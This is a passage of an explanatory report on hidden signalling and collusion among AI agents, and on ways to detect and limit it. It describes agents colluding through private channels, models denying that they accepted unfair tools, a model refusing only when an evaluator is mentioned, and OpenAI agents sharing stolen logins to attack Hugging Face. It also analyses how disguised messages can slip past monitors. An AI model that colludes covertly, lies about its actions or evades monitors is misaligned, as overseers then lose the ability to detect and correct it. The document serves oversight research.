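A simpler version of the game came close to testing this. After eight rounds, the researchers continued each game both with and without telling the agents whether the receiver had guessed correctly. Pairs finished about 29 percentage points higher when they kept getting this feedback. But the feedback also helped the agents learn the code, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

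The incentive isn't enough by itself. In the security test, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the receiver, Sol and its sister model Terra got the secret across almost every time. Claude Opus 5 did so in only three of ten games, and a third GPT-5.6 model, Luna, did no better than chance.

### Selection in training

Training can favour hidden messages even if no model is trying to hide anything. Suppose agents in training help each other 100 times, 95 times openly and 5 times in wording that a monitor tends to miss. The monitor catches 90% of the open exchanges and 20% of the disguised ones, and training discourages whatever it catches. About 9.5 open exchanges and 4 disguised ones escape, so the disguised share rises from 5% to about 30%. If the next 100 exchanges have that mix, disguised ones make up about 77% of those that escape. Real training shifts the mix more gradually, but in the same direction.

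As with encoded reasoning, training can only strengthen hidden exchanges that already occur. The exchanges must also improve the agents' scores, and the monitor's verdicts must influence training. Developers could test this explanation by training two copies of a model on the same tasks and penalising detected exchanges in only one. If both copies then hid messages equally often, the penalty would not be the cause.

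The penalised models that replaced forbidden words in their chains of thought show part of this process, but they reasoned alone and faced a simple word filter. The July incident may show a different part, in which training strengthened the agents' habit of communicating but not of disguising their messages.

### A deliberate plan

A plan against the operators requires much more of a system. The system needs an aim that conflicts with theirs and lasts beyond one task, some idea of what they can see, and a receiver it expects to cooperate.

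Planning alone doesn't show that agents have an aim beyond their task, since OpenAI's agents planned at length mostly to pass their tests. Researchers could check whether agents keep signalling once they can get full marks without it. If they stop, the task was probably the reason for the signalling. This evidence is weaker when a system can recognise a test, because it might start signalling again afterwards.

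Agents could also have a hidden channel before they have a misaligned goal. Clark fears that communicating makes it easier for agents to develop such goals. If so, finding only task-related messages today would not rule out a misaligned plan later.

### When does hiding pay?

Hiding is more likely when it pays, whether an agent works this out or training finds it by trial and error. In a simple model, a hidden exchange is better than silence when

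G > pL + C

Here G is the gain from the exchange, p is the chance that overseers discover it, L is the penalty if they do, and C measures the drawbacks of hiding it, such as extra text or decoding mistakes.

Suppose an exchange is worth 10 points. Sending a message openly subtracts nothing, but overseers always notice it. A simple disguise subtracts 2 points, and overseers notice it 20% of the time. A careful disguise subtracts 7 points, and they notice it 5% of the time. The table shows the average result in points, with silence scoring zero.

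| Penalty | Open message | Simple disguise | Careful disguise | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 3 | Open message |
| 10 | 0 | 6 | 2.5 | Simple disguise |
| 30 | −20 | 2 | 1.5 | Simple disguise |
| 50 | −40 | −2 | 0.5 | Careful disguise |
| 70 | −60 | −6 | −0.5 | Silence |

Raising the penalty from 30 to 50 would stop agents that knew only the simple disguise. Agents that also knew the careful disguise would switch to it, and the overseers' chance of catching them would fall from 20% to 5%. A penalty above 60 would stop these agents too. But if overseers caught the careful disguise only 1% of the time, the penalty would have to exceed 300, and if they never caught it, no penalty would be large enough.

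False alarms weaken penalties further. If overseers wrongly punish 10% of silent agents and the penalty is 50 points, a silent agent loses 5 points on average. The simple disguise loses only 2 points, so it is again better than silence.

Reducing the gain doesn't have this drawback. If agents could get most of the same help through an approved channel, so that a hidden exchange added only 1 point, neither disguise would be worth using, whatever the penalty.

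Motwani and colleagues analyse a special case. They divide an agent's objective into a main goal, such as increasing the value of a portfolio, and conditions on how to pursue it, such as not committing fraud. They assume that secret collusion helps with the main goal as much as open collusion does, and that only open collusion is punished. In the formula above, p and C are then both zero, so secret collusion is the best choice if it brings any gain.

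They also rank open collusion below honest behaviour, which follows from those assumptions only if the punishment is larger than the gain. Their main conclusion doesn't depend on this ranking, but it does depend on hiding being free and completely safe. The analysis therefore shows how an incentive for secrecy can arise, but not how often real agents face one.

The formula is easiest to apply in training, where a penalty is a lower reward. It is less clear what a deployed agent could lose.

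### What agents do when they can collude

*Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do with a private channel when nobody tells them to misuse it. Teams of agents worked on shared jobs, such as dividing up software tasks, and discussed them on a public channel. The researchers also gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel, described no differently from the public one. They compared 19 models with and without the private channel, using the same ten starting set-ups for each.

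A language model rated how collusive the conversations looked on a scale from 0 to 5. The private channel raised this rating by 0.51 points on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.35 to 0.71. A second measure was whether the pair's choices served its own interests better than the other agents' choices served theirs. This advantage grew in 11 of the 19 models, but at least 11 would show an increase about a third of the time if the channel had no effect. The average increase was not statistically significant.

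According to the paper's abstract, most models show a propensity to collude, but that claim is too strong for these results. Some of what the agents say to each other looks harmless. In a private message that the paper gives as an example of unprompted collusion, an agent picks a task that suits it and proposes that the two "avoid duplicates and cover more ground". Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having an extra channel. Giving the same two agents a second public channel would help separate the two effects.

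A longer test of GPT-4.1-mini did find a significant advantage for the pair, but the researchers had picked this model because its earlier result was large. Instructions had a much clearer effect on how agents talked. When the researchers told pairs to maximise their joint reward, the collusion rating rose by at least one point in 15 models, compared with two models without that instruction.

Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, asked agents outright whether they wanted an unfair advantage. One of their two games was a card game in which four players bluff about their cards and only the next player can challenge a bluff. The researchers offered an agent either a secret channel to another player or secret hints for the pair. They told the agent that the tool was unfair to the other players, and the agent could refuse without penalty.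 If it accepted, it chose a partner, who also had to agree.

Ten of the 12 models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused them. When the offer described the same tools neutrally, without mentioning the unfairness, Claude accepted the channel every time and Qwen accepted it 58% of the time.

Four small models then played using the tools. About 74% of their secret messages in the card game included a promise not to challenge each other. The colluding players' challenge rate fell from 98% to 31%, and their average score rose from about 10 to 32 points per game.

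The acceptance rates probably overstate how willing models are to break rules, because the offer came from the game's designer, which made the channel look like part of the game. When Zeng and Rudzicz removed the designer from the offer, GPT-4.1's acceptance rate fell from 100% to 52% and a small Qwen model's fell to zero. Eight of the 12 models still accepted the channel at least 96% of the time.

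The instruction to win also mattered less than a purely reward-based explanation would predict. When it was removed, all eight open-weight models gave the same answers as before, although they could still see the scoring rules. GPT-4.1 kept accepting the channel, but its acceptance of hints fell from 100% to 14%.

A warning about ethics alone reduced acceptance of the channel to between 0% and 16% in the larger models. Adding a threat of disqualification or lost points had mixed effects. It roughly halved the remaining acceptance in three small models, but Mixtral's acceptance of hints rose from zero to 52%.

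Zeng and Rudzicz repeated the offers with four newer models and asked agents that had accepted a neutral offer whether they had accepted it. The table covers the secret channel. Its last column comes from 15 cases per model in which the observer could not check the record and there was no penalty for admitting to having accepted.

| Model | Accepted unfair offer | Accepted neutral offer | Accepted neutral offer when an evaluator could see | Later denied accepting |
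|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 100% | 100% | 13% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 100% | 100% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 100% | 82% | 0% |

Sonnet 5 seems to behave better only when it is observed, which would fit a deliberate plan. But it also refused every offer when told that an evaluator could *not* see its decision, so just mentioning an evaluator may have been enough to make it refuse.

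No model denied accepting the channel when the observer could check the record, which fits the payoff test. When the observer couldn't check, a 10-point penalty for having accepted raised Sol's denial rate to 40% but lowered GPT-5.5's to 13%. The test can't explain that drop, or why models denied accepting the channel when admitting it carried no penalty. Sonnet 5 even denied accepting tools that were open to every player, so its denials may have little to do with collusion.

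In both studies, the researchers supplied the private channel, so the results concern only agents' willingness to use one. Agents would need more than that willingness to build a hidden channel themselves.

### Does closing visible channels encourage hidden ones?

In August 2026, expertium posted news of the OpenAI incident in *expertium's shortform* on the forum LessWrong. One commenter replied that agents able to share hidden information now had an advantage in training. The commenter suggested that it might therefore be safer to leave them a channel that is fairly easy to detect than to close every channel.

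Another commenter objected that the agents wrote in plain English, and used folder names because these were the easiest option. On this view, training favours communication that ordinary security measures don't block, but this is no reason to expect messages that could fool a monitoring model.

The original commenter agreed that agents had no need to disguise their messages yet, but thought that repeatedly closing their channels could create one. Disguising a message might eventually become easier than finding another unwatched place to write. People who occasionally close a channel have little influence on training, but OpenAI has since begun monitoring chains of thought in all its training runs, and automated monitors can catch attempts far more often than people do. The commenter also saw reasons for calm, including earlier findings that models could write hidden messages only if they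 had an unmonitored place to work them out.

The agents' response to losing their first board is weak evidence about what repeated closures would do. They soon built another and wrote just as openly, which seems to support the sceptic. But the model that rebuilt it had trained while the first board was still up, so the closure could not have affected its training.

If agents lose reward when a monitor catches an exchange, training favours whatever the monitor misses. A monitor that only alerts staff creates no direct training pressure to evade it. Closing a channel also encourages covert signalling, though less strongly, because agents can still benefit from communicating secretly but no longer from communicating openly.

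Leaving a channel open is also risky because agents used the July board to share stolen login details and organise an attack. OpenAI could instead reduce what agents gain from such a board, for example by removing impossible tasks from its tests.

### Reasons to expect little covert signalling

Copies of a model don't automatically share a goal. Each has its own task and context, and if training rewards only its own score, helping another copy may not benefit it. But some agents on the July board risked their own tasks for the group, though some had less to lose than it appears. In a message quoted by METR, one recruiter argued that an agent would lose "NO scoring value" because it had already seen its flag by a method the agents expected the scorer to reject.

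Agents have also helped agents outside their own test. *The Agents That Hacked Hugging Face Left Notes for Each Other*, an article by the law firm Steptoe, reports that agents in separate runs at the UK's AI Security Institute, most of which used Anthropic's Mythos 5, left messages in a public code repository, and later agents used them.

Two AI systems don't need a shared goal to signal covertly if both benefit. In the experiments by Zeng and Rudzicz, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose GPT-4.1 as its partner for 99% of the hint offers it accepted, and nearly all of these alliances went ahead, even though different companies made the two models. But one unwilling model can block a lot of collusion. GPT-4.1 nearly always chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 for hints, and Claude always refused, so only 3% of GPT-4.1's hint offers led to an alliance.

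Establishing a convention also uses resources. In the payoff example, the simple disguise gains 6 points per exchange when the penalty is 10. If agreeing on the code subtracts 60 points, the agents need ten exchanges to break even, so a code isn't worthwhile for agents that meet once. For agents that exchange 1,000 messages, the loss is only 0.06 points per message.

The code can also take little effort to maintain. After 60 rounds of the security test by Dineen and colleagues, receivers who could see only the last eight rounds still identified the secret about 96% of the time. But this code had only four meanings, and the same two agents practised it with feedback after every round. A code with more meanings, used between changing partners, would take more effort to maintain.

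Finally, training models to be honest might also discourage them from signalling covertly. Opus 5's behaviour offers some support, since it never denied accepting a tool, even when nobody could check. But it accepted the openly unfair channel every time the offer didn't mention an evaluator. Sonnet 5 refused the unfair offer but denied that it had accepted the neutral one, so honest answers and fair play evidently don't always go together.

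An AI system can covertly reveal a secret through its choice among accurate summaries, so training that penalises only lies might not affect covert signalling. Developers could test this by giving one of two copies of a model extra honesty training that never mentions hidden messages, then comparing how often each copy leaks a secret when doing so would improve its score.

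## How can hidden signalling be measured and detected?

A monitor that reads one message at a time can miss a signal whose meaning depends on earlier exchanges. In the experiments by Dineen and colleagues, for example, the choice among accurate summaries was such a signal.

An operator can detect more by looking at many rounds together. The secret is part of the sender's input, so the operator can log it and count how often each summary accompanies each secret. If a summary appears in 25% of all rounds but in 90% of the rounds with one secret, the sender's choice depends on the secret, even though no single summary is suspicious.

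### How much a message gives away

In 2009 the computer scientist Geoffrey Smith proposed measuring a leak by how much it helps someone guess the secret in one try:

leakage = log₂ (chance of guessing right after the message / chance before it)

With four equally likely secrets, a receiver has a 25% chance of guessing the right one before reading the message. If the receiver guesses correctly 95% of the time after reading it, the leakage is log₂ (0.95 / 0.25), or about 1.93 bits out of a possible 2. An observer who reads the same message and is still right only 25% of the time has gained log₂ (0.25 / 0.25), or zero bits.

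Smith's measure assumes a guesser who makes the best possible use of the message. A real observer may do worse, so their score is only a lower limit on the leak. Small tests add uncertainty. An observer who is right in 10 of 40 rounds could have a true success rate of up to about 40%, a gain of almost 0.7 bits. With 250 right out of 1,000, the upper limit on the gain falls to about 0.15 bits.

Smith based the measure on the chance of guessing the secret correctly because the average amount of information leaked can hide a serious risk. Suppose the secret is a random number with 65,536 possible values, or 16 bits. One program reveals the whole number one time in eight and otherwise reveals nothing, while another always reveals two of the 16 bits. Both leak 2 bits on average. But someone who sees the first program's output can guess the number about 12.5% of the time, compared with 0.006% for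 the second. By Smith's measure, the first program leaks 13 bits and the second leaks 2.

The measure can also make a serious leak look trivial when the secret is a rare event. If 1% of customers are fraudsters and a message identifies them perfectly, the chance of correctly guessing whether a customer is a fraudster rises only from 99% to 100%, a leak of about 0.015 bits. In a test with equal numbers of honest and fraudulent customers, the same message would leak a full bit.

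### Comparing two readers

Cachin's definition of secrecy requires a known distribution of ordinary covers, which nobody has for a model's written reasoning. The method Anwar and colleagues published in February 2026 doesn't need one, because it compares what two readers can do with the same text. The readers are the intended receiver and what they call a sentinel, a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the code.

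Both readers attempt the same task with and without the text. Each reader's gain is its best achievable score with the text minus its best achievable score without it. The "steganographic gap" is then

gap = receiver's gain − sentinel's gain

and a text counts as steganographic if the gap is positive. Suppose two agents each have to identify one malicious network connection out of four, and both are right 25% of the time without a message. With the message, the receiver is right 95% of the time and the sentinel 35%. The receiver has gained 70 percentage points and the sentinel 10, so the gap is 60 points. Dividing by the receiver's gain gives a normalised gap of 0.86, which means that the sentinel could use only about a seventh of what was useful to the receiver. If the message openly named the connection, both agents would gain 70 points and the gap would be zero.

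This comparison can reveal a message even if its statistics match ordinary text exactly, because it measures the difference in the receiver's decisions. The gap depends on how much the message helps with the task, so a single decisive bit can produce a large one, while a long hidden message that doesn't help produces none. But the auditor must be able to intercept the text, replay it to both readers, test their responses safely, and see the effect during the test.

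Current models are bad at hiding their reasoning, so Anwar and colleagues mostly inserted the codes themselves. In one experiment, they used a simple cipher to encode a growing share of the words in a model's reasoning before showing it to the sentinel. The normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 to 1. When the sentinel was a much smaller model, the gap was below zero at low levels of encoding, because the weaker model had more to gain from reading another model's reasoning.

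They also trained models to track a coin through a series of flips using code words. A model with four code words had a normalised gap of 0.92 over a sentinel that knew none of them, and 0.29 over one that knew two. A model with only two code words had a gap of 0.70 over a sentinel that knew neither. The sentinel was missing two words in both of the last two cases, but the gaps were very different, so an auditor can't estimate the gap by counting the words the sentinel doesn't know. Giving the sentinel longer to think narrowed the gap, and its reasoning showed that it was working out the code.

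In a third experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in cipher while it planted a flaw in a program. Sentinels based on GPT-4.1 recovered more of the hidden information than those based on the newer GPT-5. Models from the same family may share patterns that help them decode each other's output, so a sentinel related to the suspect model could work better than a more capable but unrelated one.

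### What a zero gap leaves open

The measured gap depends on the task the auditor chooses. Anwar and colleagues put the words of a model's reasoning into cipher but left the numbers alone. The sentinel could still use the reasoning to answer maths questions, so the gap on that task was near zero. The gap was large when the task was to find remarks showing that the model knew it was being tested. An auditor who had tried only the maths questions would have missed these hidden remarks.

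Forbidden information can also get through when the gap is zero. In another experiment, a model summarised loan applications and then decided on each loan from its own summary. In the training data, the applicant's nationality determined the right decision, and the researchers penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to write negative summaries for one nationality and positive ones for the other, and its decisions became about 90% accurate, while a rule using only income and expenses would have reached 70%. The untrained version of the model, acting as sentinel, also used the tone, and both made the right decision 88% of the time. Since any capable reader could use the tone, the summaries aren't steganographic under this definition, but a bank that had forbidden decisions based on nationality would still want to know about such summaries.

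The choice of sentinel can change the result. In a related test, the planted signal was a favourable or unfavourable reading of the applicant's job and education. This time the sentinel had been trained on ordinary summaries, and it scored only 72%, while the receiver scored 100%. The sentinel had probably learned to rely on the finances and ignore the tone, which the untrained sentinel had used in the earlier experiment.

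A weak sentinel can cause false alarms. With another planted signal, the gap was 52 points, partly because the sentinel was unfamiliar with the layout of the summaries. When the researchers had the sentinel rewrite each summary in its own style before deciding, its accuracy rose from 48% to 65% and the gap fell to about 35 points. Anwar and colleagues recommend trying several sentinels, because a gap that persists with very capable ones is less likely to be due only to a difference in ability. The test can also miss a hidden signal if the receiver performs below its real ability, for example because it recognises the audit. A positive gap doesn't show whether the sender meant to hide anything.

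### Swapping the message

A message can reveal hidden information without influencing its receiver. In 2019, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues found that agents trained to play simple games sometimes sent messages that matched their own next move, but the messages hardly affected their partners' choices. They argued that researchers should test for influence directly, by changing the message and checking whether the receiver acts differently.

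Suppose an agent has read summary B and blocked connection 2. A tester can replay the same decision 100 times with B and 100 times with C, another accurate summary of the same report. The replays are repeated because a language model may choose differently even when its input is the same. If the agent blocks connection 2 in 90 replays with B and 5 with C, its decision depends strongly on which summary it reads.

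This alone doesn't show that the influence is hidden, since replacing "block connection 2" with "block connection 3" would also change what the agent does. The swap is most informative when the two messages mean the same thing to an ordinary reader. The tester can check this by giving both summaries to a sentinel. If the sentinel blocks connection 2 about 25 times with either summary, the difference between the summaries affects only the receiver.

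Schulz and colleagues used a version of the test on a single model by changing one value in its hidden notes and looking for the error in later steps. The test is harder to interpret when the replacement looks out of place. The Mistral agents that cooperated less after receiving a program's random numbers may have been reacting to how odd the numbers looked, so testers should swap in real messages from other rounds where possible. A receiver that gets the same information by two routes may also ignore a change to one of them.

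### Testing for the ability itself

The swap test and the steganographic gap are most useful when an auditor already has a suspicious text. Developers also want to know in advance whether a model can disguise its reasoning. Schulz and colleagues point out that a clean chain of thought can be part of a safety case. If a task is too long for a model to do without writing out its reasoning, and its chain of thought never mentions the task, then the model isn't doing it. This argument fails if the chain of thought could have a second meaning.

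In a test for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic tried to find out whether its model's reasoning contained such a meaning. According to Anwar and colleagues, who wrote in April, no other leading developer had publicly reported a test to rule out encoded reasoning. Anthropic's method has three steps:

1. Collect written reasoning that led the model to correct answers, and have another model reword it.
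2. Take two copies of the base model from which the suspect model was trained. Train one on the original reasoning and the other on the reworded version.
3. Compare the two copies on new problems. If the copy trained on the original reasoning does better, the exact wording may have carried something useful.

Either result is ambiguous. If the copies do equally well, there may have been no code, the rewording may have left a code intact, or the base model may not have learned the code from the examples. If the second copy does worse, the rewording may have removed a code or just damaged the reasoning.

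Shiromani's *Detecting Steganographic Reasoning Capability via Transfer Learning Effects* (December 2026) examines whether a given model can disguise its reasoning. Transfer learning means that training on one task changes how well a model does on another. In principle, a model that can already disguise its reasoning has less to learn, so it should master a new task that requires this skill faster than a similar model that can't.

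But learning speed is hard to interpret without a comparison. In the experiments by Schulz and colleagues, the amount of training needed for disguised reasoning varied widely between models and tasks, so a model that learns quickly didn't necessarily have the skill already. A convincing transfer test would compare copies of the same model, including one deliberately taught to reason in disguise, to check that the test can detect the skill. It would also need to test for both disguised reasoning and hidden messages, since a model can have one skill without the other.

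### What safeguards can establish, and what they damage

An operator who can't measure hidden signalling reliably may still be able to limit it. The table compares three ways to do this.

| Safeguard | What it can establish | Effect on legitimate content |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting information flow | Confidential data did not reach an uncleared agent by any path the system controls | Blocks useful messages along with harmful ones |
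| Rewriting messages | The receiver did not see the sender's exact wording | Details change or disappear |
| Reading chains of thought | The model wrote about a forbidden aim or action | None, unless a false alarm stops the work |

In 2025, Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft described a way to restrict information flow between AI agents and their tools. The system labels each piece of data by how confidential it is, and anything an agent produces from confidential data gets the same label. Before a message goes out, an ordinary program checks its label against what the recipient is allowed to see. The program doesn't have to recognise a hidden message, so it works equally well however cleverly the message is hidden.

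Under such a rule, an agent that knew where enemy troops were would need clearance to send a route planner even a harmless summary of a public report. The operator could avoid this by having an agent that had never seen the secret write the summary. When the message has to depend on the secret, the operator could instead allow only four fixed replies, which limits the leak to 2 bits per message, as Lampson's strict format limited the leak through the bill. The guarantee covers only the paths that the system controls. OpenAI's agents wrote to each other through a package store that nobody had treated as a way to communicate.

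Rewriting messages lets more hidden signals through. Anwar and colleagues planted six signals in loan summaries and had a model reword the summaries lightly or aggressively. The receiver made the right decision every time from the original summaries, and at least 84% of the time after light rewording for five of the six signals. Aggressive rewording reduced its accuracy to between 38% and 74% for the four signals that depended on layout or wording. Accuracy was still at least 95% for the two signals carried by the summary's meaning, which any faithful rewording has to keep.

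Aggressive rewording also damaged the summaries. A language model that compared 600 pairs judged that 16% had lost or changed important content, compared with 3% after light rewording. In one example, a year's expenses became a month's. The damage also favoured applicants. On summaries with no hidden signal, a sentinel's accuracy fell from 67% to 59% on applications that deserved rejection and rose from 71% to 74% on the others. Vaguer wording seems to have removed bad news, such as high expenses.

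Rewording may work better if it is meant to make hidden content readable instead of destroying it. For the coin task, the researchers trained a small model to reword reasoning so that a sentinel could use it, while the original model still gave the same answers. This almost closed the gap, but the training needed a task with known answers.

### Would reading the reasoning have helped?

Reading chains of thought doesn't alter the messages, and the July incident suggests that it can be very effective when agents write openly. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was already monitoring many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not the hacking tests behind the attack. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in and more than a week before the 19 July security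 alert that led the company to the agents.

That estimate may be optimistic for future incidents. OpenAI used what it learned during its investigation to make its monitors better at finding this kind of behaviour, and they would not have that advantage with a new kind of misbehaviour.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented models' poor control over their reasoning as reassuring for this type of monitoring. Six months later, Astra had much greater control, which weakens that reassurance. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, describes research suggesting that monitoring can fail when a model's reasoning is the main clue that something is wrong. In the July incident, the agents' actions also gave clues. OpenAI ran some of the transcripts through a separate system that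 reviews actions, and it would have flagged many of the dangerous ones.

If hidden signalling is rare, false alarms limit how much any monitor can help. Suppose 100 out of a million transcripts each month contain a hidden message. A monitor that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would produce 80 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so only about 7% of its alarms would be correct. An auditor could use the steganographic gap or a swap test to check the flagged transcripts, which would take far less work than testing all million.

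Someone also has to act on a correct alarm. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) recounts that OpenAI's staff let the test continue after the alert of 27 June. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If all the false alarms in the example above were that severe, responders would have to clear about 33 a day.
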